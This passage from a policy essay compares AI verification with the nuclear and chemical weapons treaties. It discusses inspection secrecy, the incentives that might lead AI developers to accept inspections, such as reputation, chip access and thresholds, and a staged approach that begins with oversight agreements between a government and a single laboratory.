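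Treaties on nuclear weapons come closer to solving the secrecy problem. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors have sometimes measured the outside of an object, or looked at it under a cover, without seeing the design inside. This works well for a treaty that only limits the number of warheads, but it would not help much with a rule about what an AI model can do.

The nuclear system is therefore probably the better guide to monitoring hardware. The chemical one is more useful for dealing with companies, because it has detailed procedures for facility agreements, classification and disputed reports. Neither shows how to examine a model's contents without putting them at risk.

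### What might bring AI companies to consent

The chemical industry had four main reasons to accept the Convention: concern for its own reputation, the threat of trade penalties, limits on which companies the treaty covered, and the confidentiality rules. All four have some counterpart in AI.

Reputation could matter a great deal after a serious accident. Harack argues that AI companies may fear a disaster like Chernobyl, which could damage the whole industry whichever company caused it. But the chemical companies that backed a ban no longer made chemical weapons, so they lost no sales from it, whereas a limit on advanced AI could restrict the developers' most important product.

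Trade may be a stronger motive for accepting inspections than it was for chemicals, where the disputed $600 million was about 1 per cent of the American industry's exports. Governments could make access to advanced chips depend on inspections, and few developers could manage without those chips. Inspections might also increase sales. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how foreign buyers used AI chips, they might not need such broad export bans. Harack adds that one verification system could show compliance with several sets of rules, which would save companies money.

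Thresholds would spare most companies that use AI, just as the Convention spares those that handle small amounts of a chemical. That would reduce the number of opponents but not necessarily their power, since the companies still subject to inspection would be among the richest in the industry. They might accept inspections if their competitors had to accept them too. The large chemical producers asked for more plants to be inspected, partly to share the burden.

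Confidentiality is harder to judge because no leading developer appears to have publicly stated the terms on which it would admit foreign inspectors. Anthropic's proposed transparency rules would let companies redact their secrets, and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in November 2026, promises outside testing only "where appropriate". Both leave developers considerable control over what outsiders see. The chemical industry was much more specific. By 1989 Will Carpenter was openly discussing how much confidential information the industry would have to give up under a good treaty.

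Krawec expects some developers to volunteer more information in the hope of preventing stricter laws. Their reports could be useful, but a company with that motive would have little reason to disclose its most embarrassing results.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend starting with oversight agreements between a government and an AI laboratory while governments prepare a later international inspectorate. Developers would probably accept their own government's inspectors more easily than a rival's. They could also learn from these early inspections, as chemical companies did from their trial inspections, which requests they could safely meet and which safeguards they should demand before any foreign inspectors arrived.
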